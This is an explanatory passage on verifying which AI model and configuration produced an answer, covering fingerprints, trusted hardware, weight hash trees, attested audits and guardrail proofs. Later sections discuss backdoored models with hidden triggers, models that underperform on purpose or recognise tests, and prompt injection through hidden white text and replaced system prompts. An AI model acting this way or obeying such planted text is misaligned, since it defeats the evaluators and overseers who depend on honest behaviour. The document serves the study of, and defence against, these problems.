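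The statement is harder to read when it depends on concepts that Lean's main library doesn't yet define. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. A second AI model could compare such a statement with the original paper, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that it might misread the paper in the same way as the first. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to write mathematics in Lean, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

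The company Axiom has used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. The successful proof is some evidence that these definitions are right, because an error in one of them could easily have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. Anyone who wants to confirm the theorem's meaning still has to read those 5,600 lines. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

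## Attesting which AI model gave an answer

Anyone who uses one AI model to check another needs to know that the answers came from two different models. Customers usually reach a model by sending its name and their question to a provider's server. The answer comes back labeled with that name, but customers can't see which model produced it.

A provider can save money without changing the model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several ways, including using a smaller model at busy times, doing less reasoning before each answer, and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Customers who see only the text are unlikely to notice if the provider does this to a small share of requests. Resellers add to the problem. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services that claim to be compatible with well-known companies' models. These services appeared in 187 research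 papers.

### When the name stays and the system changes

Honest providers can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

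Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a name for what was missing: referential stability. Let r(i, c) be the system that a customer reaches by using the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, region and type of account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if there is a single system s for which

r(i, c) = s for every c in C.

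Here s means the whole configuration, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the system prompt (instructions the provider adds before the user's question), the safety filters, the settings, the serving software and the hardware.

Whether a name keeps referring to the same system depends on how people look the system up and how widely they want to use the name. A file's hash refers to the same file for everyone, at any time. A version label in a software project normally stays with one version, but only because the developers choose not to move it.

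When the same name can refer to different systems, people can't safely rely on others' findings about a model. Suppose researchers report that a model refuses one kind of dangerous request, and another team gets a different result a month later. The researchers may have made a mistake, the second team may have used a different method, or the provider may have changed the system. Similarly, a regulator who approved a model before its release can't easily tell whether the public receives the approved version. A customer who reads a test of a freely available model and then rents it from a hosting company can't easily tell whether it is the model that was tested.

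### Counting OpenAI's fingerprints

With each answer, OpenAI's older programming interface returned a short code called system_fingerprint that was supposed to identify the configuration that had produced the answer. OpenAI told developers to treat a change in this code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names, or 69,600 in total. They always sent the same question with the same settings, from one account in the United States, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. Four of the names included a date, which OpenAI uses to mark a fixed version, or snapshot, of a model:

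| Model | Date in the name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most consistent snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and two of its observations chosen at random would match less than 19 per cent of the time. The probability of a match is p₁² + p₂² + …, where p₁, p₂ and so on are each fingerprint's share of the observations. This sum cannot exceed the largest share.

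The fingerprint covers the whole configuration, so moving a request to a different kind of server or updating the serving software could change it. OpenAI therefore did not necessarily change the weights 37 times. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the fingerprint, but routine differences between servers probably explain most of the variation, since a company is very unlikely to retrain a model 223 times in two months. The study counted fingerprints but did not test whether the answers changed along with them.

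The code seems to contain some information about the model. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other model name. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which is expected because the undated name points to that snapshot, according to OpenAI's documentation.

But a matching fingerprint wouldn't prove that the weights were the same either. OpenAI chooses and sends the fingerprint, so a customer who relies on it is trusting OpenAI's own claim. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as obsolete and left it out of its newer interface.

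### From the chip to the answer

Attestation can replace the provider's word with evidence that the customer checks. A single report is not enough, because an AI model's answer depends on more components than an ordinary program's output. The customer needs a chain of evidence with seven links:

1. **Processor.** The main processor signs a report on the protected virtual machine, as in the earlier sections.
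2. **GPU.** The model's calculations mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Each GPU needs its own key, certificate and report, and evidence that it is attached to this virtual machine.
3. **Serving software.** This program loads the model, passes questions to it and returns the answers. The measurement has to cover it.
4. **Weights.** The customer needs a hash of the weights, and a reason to believe that the serving software can load only those.
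5. **System prompt and settings.** These can change the answers a great deal even if the weights stay the same.
6. **Connection key.** The encrypted connection has to end inside the machine that produced the reports.
7. **Signed answer.** A signature has to link the answer to the question and to the attested machine.

sol pbc, a small company that sells journal software, described a service with most of these links in November 2026. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, explain that customers with older computers can send work to a model on a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. Before the customer's program sends anything, it checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a statement from the virtual TPM about what the machine started, and the GPU's evidence against Nvidia's root keys. The reference values are built into the open-source program on the customer's computer,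 so the company can't change them for one customer without releasing a new version to everyone. The protected machine then signs a value that both ends calculate from the live connection, which is the defence against relays that Sardar and colleagues recommend. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

The GPU link is easy to get wrong. TEE.fail passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. Some newer systems have the protected virtual machine check an accelerator's identity and settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

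System prompts and settings are harder to cover because providers change them often. If they are in the measured disk image, any change alters the measurement. If the operator supplies them at runtime, the attestation report stays the same whatever they contain. The operator could then shorten the model's reasoning or tell it to recommend a particular product, and every check would still pass. To prevent this, the serving software could accept instructions only from the measured image, or it could include a hash of the instructions in the signature on each answer.

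A customer who has checked the connection knows where an answer came from, but can't prove it to anyone else. Both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same keys, so the customer could have written the answer. A signature solves this. The protected machine creates a signing key, k, puts the hash of its public half in the attestation report, and signs each exchange:

sign_k(H(question), H(answer)).

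An auditor can check this signature months later if the customer keeps the attestation report with it. *AEX* proposes a way to add such signatures to existing services without changing the format of their answers, even if an answer arrives in pieces or passes through a reseller. A signature made with an ordinary company key would prove only that the company sent the answer. A signature identifies the model only if its key belongs to a machine whose software and weights the customer has checked.

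### Weights that load after the measurement

The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor loads first. The model's weights are far larger than the rest of the software, so they are usually still on disk at that point. The measurement is therefore the same whichever model the serving software loads.

The obvious solution is to hash the weights before using them, but this can take an ordinary processor several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). An attacker could also change the data after the processor has hashed it but before the GPU receives it. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself. This can speed up the hashing on current hardware, but at publication, its protection against tampering depended on a future Intel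 feature that securely connects a protected virtual machine to its GPU.

Tinfoil, a company that rents out AI models on protected machines, uses a hash tree instead. The following description of its tool, Modelwrap, and all performance figures come from Tinfoil (2026).

Modelwrap downloads a particular version of a model, arranges the files in a standard way and packs them into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hashes each block and combines the hashes into a single root hash. Transparency logs use the same structure, but Modelwrap combines 128 hashes at a time instead of two.

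A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks. Dividing by 128 and rounding up at each step gives

34,179,688 → 267,029 → 2,087 → 17 → 1,

so the tree has four levels above the blocks' own hashes. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, which means that 128 of them fill exactly one 4-kilobyte block. The hashes therefore need an extra

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127,

or about 0.8 per cent, of the model's own size. Tinfoil measured the same figure.

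The root is only 32 bytes long. Tinfoil puts it in the virtual machine's kernel start-up settings, which the processor measures at launch. When the serving software later reads a block of the model, a Linux kernel component called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the kernel returns an error instead of the data. Android phones have used the same component to protect their system software since 2013.

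The launch report therefore shows that the machine started with a particular root and a kernel that rejects any block that does not match that root. For a public model, customers can run Modelwrap themselves and compare the resulting root with the attested one.

The root identifies the data on the disk, but customers also need to know what the serving software does with it. The software could round the weights to fewer digits while loading them, or add a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. It could also ignore the disk and forward every question to another company's model. To rule this out, somebody has to read the software's source code, which must be public and match the measured program. dm-verity no longer checks the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so their protection then depends on the GPU.

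### Where the expected hash comes from

The root needs a reference value, like any other measurement. For public models, the publisher can supply one by signing the model. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the format, in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions.

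Users normally check such a signature after downloading the model. Tinfoil points out that this does not protect against a dishonest host that alters the disk afterwards, whereas dm-verity checks the data on every read. The signature identifies the publisher's files, and dm-verity's hash tree keeps the machine from reading anything else. To connect the two, a customer has to build the disk image from the signed files and confirm that it produces the attested root.

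### Committing to secret weights

Many companies won't publish their models' weights, but they can still publish a hash of them, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash alone, and the company cannot find different weights with the same hash.

If a model is secret, customers can use the root to check that the model hasn't changed since last month, or that two people in different countries are using the same one. They can't tell from the root how good or how large the model is. When the root changes, they also can't tell whether one file was corrected or the whole model was replaced. An auditor with confidential access to the weights could calculate the root and publish it with the results of an evaluation, as the next section discusses.

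A company may also want to hide its weights from the operator of the machines. With Tinfoil's system, it can encrypt the disk image and release the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more general scheme from the company OPAQUE, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for AI companies whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a separate service that holds the decryption key. The processor's report, and the GPU's if the AI company requires one, must contain that challenge, a measurement of the software, and a second key, used to receive the decryption key. The broker releases the decryption key only if everything meets the AI company's conditions.

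OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The public demonstration uses artificial evidence on an ordinary computer, and the 91 published tests check only the logic of the protocol. The scheme can't detect when a report was signed with an extracted attestation key, which matters because the person who controls the hardware might want to steal the model.

### Confidential AI services in late 2026

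The best-known service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers, using servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment that devices will send data only to servers that attest that they are running publicly listed software.

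In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel's TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the software attestation starts from at least two roots of trust made by different companies. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, like the lists of known processors described earlier. Apple does not rely only on TDX to isolate the virtual machine from the host. It also treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same publication rules to it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google have written open-source host software for these servers.

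Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still runs the service on its own chips as well.

Outsiders can inspect more of this service than of most others, but they still can't fully match the published code to the running service. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines the service as it was before the expansion. Apple had published the compiled programs but only part of the source code, and its builds were not reproducible. The researchers also found differences between the published source code and the running service. For example, the code contained a check on the signature of one kind of access token, but the servers accepted tokens with that signature blanked out, which can happen when a setting turns off a check. An attacker would still have needed a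 second, valid token.

The researchers could not examine the model directly, so they compared its answers over time. They concluded that Apple had served the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. In its June announcement, Apple promised to publish all the binaries but made no such promise for the weights.

In November 2026 Google announced its own hardware for this purpose, the TPU 8tx, a system built around its AI chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the system as designed for secure and confidential inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that AMD processors control the system and extend their protected environment to the AI chips. Important security details remained unpublished, and Google's documentation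 still said that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres, where they, rather than Google, would have physical access to it. AMD does not promise that SEV-SNP protects against physical attacks.

Google also runs Private AI Compute, a protected cloud service for its assistants. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) cites a public review of the service by NCC Group from November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a memory that persists across a user's devices. A service that keeps personal data, instead of deleting everything after each answer, has to protect that data through many software updates.

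Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added similar protection to its Model Vault service in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

The main differences between these services are in what an outsider can examine:

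| Service | Protected hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | Published programs, a public log, research tools, some source code | Reproducible builds (as of early 2026) and the model itself |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD processors with Google's AI chips | General descriptions | Important security details |
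| Cohere Model Vault | Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs | Attestation reports and tools to check them | The serving software's source code, which Cohere plans to publish |
| Tinfoil | Protected virtual machines | The Modelwrap source code and the root of each public model | The contents of customers' private models |
| sol pbc | AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs | The build recipe, boot file and customer's program | A public log, an independent rebuild and an outside audit |

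sol pbc publishes an unusually frank list of its own gaps. Its program doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates, and nothing in the evidence shows where a machine is or who owns it. In the week of the announcement, the company released a new disk image to fix two security flaws. The old image remained in service while customers updated, and their programs accepted either one. An attestation report would have told them truthfully that they were using a flawed version.

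Most of these services sell privacy, but attestation supports that claim only indirectly. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of an Apple service that develops photographs, with two approved versions of the software. One version only processed the picture, while the other also kept a gradient, a set of numbers that a training program would use to adjust a model. Both versions passed the same attestation and log checks, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. The researchers could reconstruct a small copy of the picture almost perfectly from the 48 kilobytes the second version kept.

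The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps data. The researchers also approved both versions themselves, so the outcome follows from the design. In Apple's real service, a version that kept data would have to appear in the public log, where somebody might examine it. But they would have to find the extra step in a compiled program, without complete source code or any difference in the output to suggest where to look.

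### What it costs, and who does not offer it

The published overheads are low, but the figures come from the companies themselves. Tinfoil found that checking the hash tree made a model take about 80 per cent longer to load from a fast disk, but did not slow it once it was in the GPU's memory. Tinfoil's figures cover only the weight check, not the encryption of data between the processor and the GPU. Google claims a "near-zero" loss of performance for the TPU 8tx. Cohere charges its Model Vault customers no more for the protected version, but it may be absorbing some of the cost.

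The largest providers do not let customers check which model answered. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of four major services as of 22 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no confidential inference. Google and Amazon sold protected machines, but their main services for renting AI models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, did not offer attested answers. Ansari concludes that the obstacle is the companies' choice of products, not a lack of technology. Customers of these services may get a contract that forbids the provider from keeping any data, but they get no evidence that they can check.

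### Recognising a model by its answers

Without the provider's help, a customer can only study the model's answers. LLMmap, a tool by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, sends the model eight specially designed questions. Ristea and Mavroudis report that it can distinguish 42 versions of language models with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Such a test would expose a reseller that charged for an expensive model but supplied a completely different one.

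Smaller changes, such as rounding the weights, need a more sensitive method. In model equality testing, by Irena Gao and colleagues, the tester sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical models will give different answers. The test therefore compares the overall pattern. Let S be the average similarity between pairs of answers from the service, R the average for pairs from the trusted copy, and B the average for pairs with one answer from each. The test calculates

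D = S + R − 2B.

If the models are identical, D should be close to zero. For example, D is 0 when S = 0.60, R = 0.58 and B = 0.59. If the service has altered its model, answers from different sources will tend to be less alike. If B falls to 0.50, for instance, D rises to 0.18. The tester then calculates how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this test used only about ten answers per question and had a median power of 77.4 per cent across a range of alterations. Power is the probability of detecting a real change, so the test would miss a typical alteration about once in four or five attempts. Repeating the test with new answers would catch more changes but also cause more false alarms.

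The test requires a trusted copy of the weights. If the weights are secret, customers can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. They may discover that the service has changed, but not whether it originally used the advertised model. Occasional substitution is also hard to detect. If a provider sends 1 in 100 requests to a cheaper model, a test with 100 answers will contain about one from that model, too few to affect the averages much.

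Normal variation between servers makes a change of model harder to detect. The fingerprint study suggests that requests to a single OpenAI model name can reach dozens of server configurations, which may give slightly different answers. A test sensitive enough to detect a small change in the weights might also raise an alarm whenever a request reached a different type of server, while a test that ignored such differences could miss the change.

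A provider that knows the test questions can defeat any of these methods, however often the questions are asked. It could recognise the questions and send them to the original model, while everyone else gets the cheaper one. It could also adjust the cheaper model until its answers to those questions match the original's, and then serve that model to everyone, including the tester.

Testers therefore have to make their requests look like ordinary traffic by sending them from different accounts and locations at different times. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the questions into a public set, which lets anyone repeat the test, and a secret set that the testers regularly replace. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while the answers to the secret ones change, the provider may have prepared for the test.

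Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators, who may face a provider with a reason to hide changes. They recommend that researchers test the answers instead, since researchers mostly need to know whether a system has changed since an earlier study. There is also a case for using both on the same service, because an operator with an extracted key could forge a report that names the right weights but would still have to produce answers that resemble the right model's.

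## Attested tests and guardrails for AI models

A customer who knows which weights produced an answer may still not know how well the model behaves. One response is to attach test results to the weights. The verifier then learns that the model with hash h scored R on test T, not only that a machine is running it. Property attestation, an idea much older than today's AI models, means attesting to what a system does and not only to which system it is.

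### Two proposals from 2004

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued that attestation should show whether a program obeys a security policy. Ordinary attestation only identifies the program, such as Outlook 5.1, so someone who connects to a remote computer has to trust the vendor about how the program behaves. The researchers proposed running programs inside a trusted virtual machine, similar to the one that runs Java. The verifier would send it a policy or analysis code, and the virtual machine would examine the program, or monitor it as it ran, and report the result. For example, it could confirm that a program used an interface that blocks arbitrary network connections. Any program with the required property could pass. The virtual machine itself still needed ordinary attestation by hash.

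Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, had a different worry. If verifiers accepted only a few familiar configurations, companies could use attestation to shut out Linux and other alternatives. In their design, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration, S, and certifies that it has a property, P:

certificate = sign(S, P).

The TPM, or software that works with it, checks that S matches the machine's real measurements and reports to the verifier only that P holds. Sadeghi and Stüble would have preferred a chip that worked out the properties itself, but they thought this difficult, if not impossible, in practice.

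Code analysis can check for a property such as "opens no network connections" because an analyst can define it in terms of the program's instructions. Nobody knows how to define "refuses dangerous requests" in terms of a model's weights, so the newer designs run the model on a test inside a trusted execution environment and sign the score.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to test an AI model when its developer and auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and train the model on them.

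| Party | What it supplies | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | The weights |
| Auditor | The test program and questions, agreed with a regulator | The questions |
| User | A prompt | The prompt |

The procedure works like this:

1. A protected machine starts from a public disk image, creates a pair of keys and puts the public key in its attestation report.
2. The developer and the auditor check the report. Each then encrypts their material for the machine and uploads it.
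3. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the uploaded code from interfering with everything else on the machine.
4. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the overall score, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. When the developer later loads the model into another protected machine to serve users, that machine compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ.
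6. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which tries to provoke toxic replies. The enclave had no access to a GPU and little memory, so they rounded the weights to 4 bits each. Speed here is in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

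| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, weights at 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave would take almost three hours to write 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens. It cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of as little as five times on GPUs with their own protection.

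The design also lets a developer test a rounded copy of a model and deploy the original. The protected machine does the rounding and signs the hashes of both versions. This proves that the copy came from the original but not that the two behave alike, so users of the original would be relying on a test score that may not apply to it. In the prototype, the rounded model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the GPU version, although the two also had different limits on the length of text they could read.

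Everyone involved has to trust Amazon, which makes the protected hardware. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each verifier choose which result to believe. But then a flaw in any one of those products could leak the weights and the questions.

### A secret model and secret questions

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report the first test of this kind with a major company's secret model. In 2026, they tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Both the model and the prompts were inside a protected machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Google Cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, using its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. A similar trial in 2024, with the UK's institute and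 Anthropic, used only the small, public GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

Benchmarks need to stay secret because they lose their value once a model has trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. If an evaluator sends prompts through a company's ordinary service, the company receives them as readable text that may end up in training data, even if nobody intends to cheat.

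The code that runs the model can also contain trade secrets, so the developer can hide parts of it from the evaluator. The system then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the machine, so the evaluator knows the hidden code can't pass the prompts to the developer.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 publication and did not measure it in the trial. They also argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat the protection. The TEE.fail researchers weakened that argument by extracting attestation keys from Intel servers without Intel's help. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the data centre, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware.

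### PAL\*M: attesting training as well as tests

A test score doesn't reveal how a developer made the model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend attestation to the steps before and after the test. For each step, a protected machine hashes what went in and what came out, then signs the hashes together with the GPU's own evidence. The prototype used Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100:

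| Step | What the signed hashes link | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | Data, settings and model design to the finished model | 401 min | 425 min |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (further training on a smaller dataset) | The old model and new data to the new model | 258 min | 262 min |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | Model and test to the score | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
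| One answer from Llama | Model and question to the answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| A conversation of 50 questions | Model, conversation and question to the answer | 227 s | 256 s |

A verifier can combine these statements. Together they might show that a developer fine-tuned a known model on a known dataset, that the resulting model got a certain score, and that this model produced a given answer.

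A large training dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on disk, where a dishonest operator could change it after the machine has hashed it. The machine therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash, like the one in a TPM register, would give a different result for each order.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. With toy hashes of 12, 25 and 40, and keeping only the remainder after division by 97,

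12 × 25 × 40 = 12,000, which leaves 69,

and 40 × 12 × 25 leaves 69 too. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 26, the result is 64. The real system calculates with a 2,048-bit prime number instead of 97. It also hashes each record together with its position, because a dishonest operator could otherwise influence the model by supplying genuine records in a different order from the one the program requested. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once.

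The times in the table are for data kept on disk. The baseline was already a protected machine, so the comparison leaves out the slowdown from TDX itself. The single answer took three times as long mainly because the machine spent 27 seconds hashing the model. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu, who also worked on PAL\*M, suggests spreading this time over many answers, or attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer. Duddu reports overheads of 0.17 to 1.17 per cent with these remedies.

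The researchers used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to verify that, under their assumptions, a dishonest operator can't forge these statements. Their analysis excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They leave training across many machines to future work, so the method isn't ready for the largest models. Proving which dataset a developer used doesn't establish that the data was good.

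### Proof-of-Guardrail

Developers often add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks an AI system's inputs, answers or actions. Users of a remote service can't tell whether the advertised guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as answer questions. A public guardrail runs inside a protected machine, as part of a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The machine measures the wrapper and the guardrail at launch, then loads the developer's private agent without measuring it. For each answer, the machine signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer.

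The team tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without protection. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. The researchers simulated attacks by changing the guardrail's code, the report or the answer, and verification detected all of them.

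The guardrails themselves did much less well. One was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On the researchers' test data it caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and it let through 89 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of all messages are unsafe. The unsafe share of the messages that pass is then

(0.05 × 0.46) / (0.05 × 0.46 + 0.95 × 0.89) = 2.6 per cent.

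Passing the filter roughly halves the risk, and even a perfect proof that the filter ran can't reduce it further. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and search for wording that gets harmful answers past it. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the protected machine, the agent could bypass the guardrail.

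In the experiments, Llama Guard also ran on an outside company's service. The report therefore proved that the wrapper had sent each message to that service, but not which model had replied. Proving which model replied would require the guardrail model to have its own attested chain from the chip to the answer, like the one in the previous section.

### What a good score leaves open

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 attested test prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/500. The auditor can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.6 per cent. Each day, a service that answers a million prompts could still give up to 6,000 harmful answers without contradicting the test result. This limit holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users ask.

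This reasoning fails if the model has a backdoor. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, perhaps a long string of characters that no tester would try. The model then passes the test, and its hash matches at every later check because the backdoor was in the weights from the beginning. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, want companies to verify signed claims about a model's origin before letting it into their systems, but they acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors. Deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour can find more than a fixed benchmark does, but according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), they test only for known patterns of attack.

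A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Attestation can't detect this, because the same weights, with the same hash, produce both kinds of behaviour. Secret questions prevent a model from learning the answers in advance, but it might still recognise the test. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

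Developers can also mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only the best ones. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose each of 27 versions would get half of all possible questions right, and each takes a 500-question test. Chance typically moves a score by about 2.2 percentage points. If it affects each version independently, the best of the 27 scores will be about 4.5 points too high on average. All 27 scores could have valid attestations. To expose the selection, a public log would have to record every test a developer started, including those with disappointing results.

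### The same weights in different circumstances

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and what it reads. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's model, the code of its web-search tool and its system prompt against approved versions before the agent acts. In one experiment, an attacker replaced the system prompt. The model refused to follow the new instructions only 27 per cent of the time without the check, which stopped the attack every time when it was used.

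Such a check works for instructions that somebody approved in advance. It can't cover a web page the agent reads for the first time, or a memory that grows with each conversation, because nobody has a reference value for them. PAL\*M can include a conversation's history in its signed hashes, but this records what the model read, not whether reading it was safe.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses an attested model to help score research grant applications. An applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the model to give the highest score. The right model could then apply the right scoring rules to the unaltered document and still reach the wrong result. Bicakci's design removes hidden text and records what it removed, but he expects attackers to keep finding new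 tricks. He concludes that attestation can show which model, rules and document the agency used, but not that the score was fair.

Some newer systems therefore attest to what an agent does while it runs. *KNOX* (2026) describes one that derives a policy from the user's original request, before the agent has read anything else, and signs a record of every model call, decision and stop. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job. This brings back the approach of Haldar and colleagues, whom the paper cites, and it works for similar reasons. A program can check a rule such as "uses only these tools", but an agent that sends a misleading email with a permitted email tool still obeys that rule. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that neither protected hardware nor a log of actions can verify that an agent's intent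 was legitimate.

### No reference value for good conduct

A publisher can supply a reference value for firmware or a model's weights, but not for good behavior, because no specification lists the right response to every possible prompt. Even for ordinary computers, Sadeghi and Stüble found that the companies demanding security properties couldn't specify them formally.

A test replaces the missing specification with a sample of prompts and a judgement of the answers. When the answers are free text, that judgement often comes from another model. Schnabl and colleagues used a small classifier to decide which replies were toxic, so its mistakes became part of the attested score. Using several AI judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

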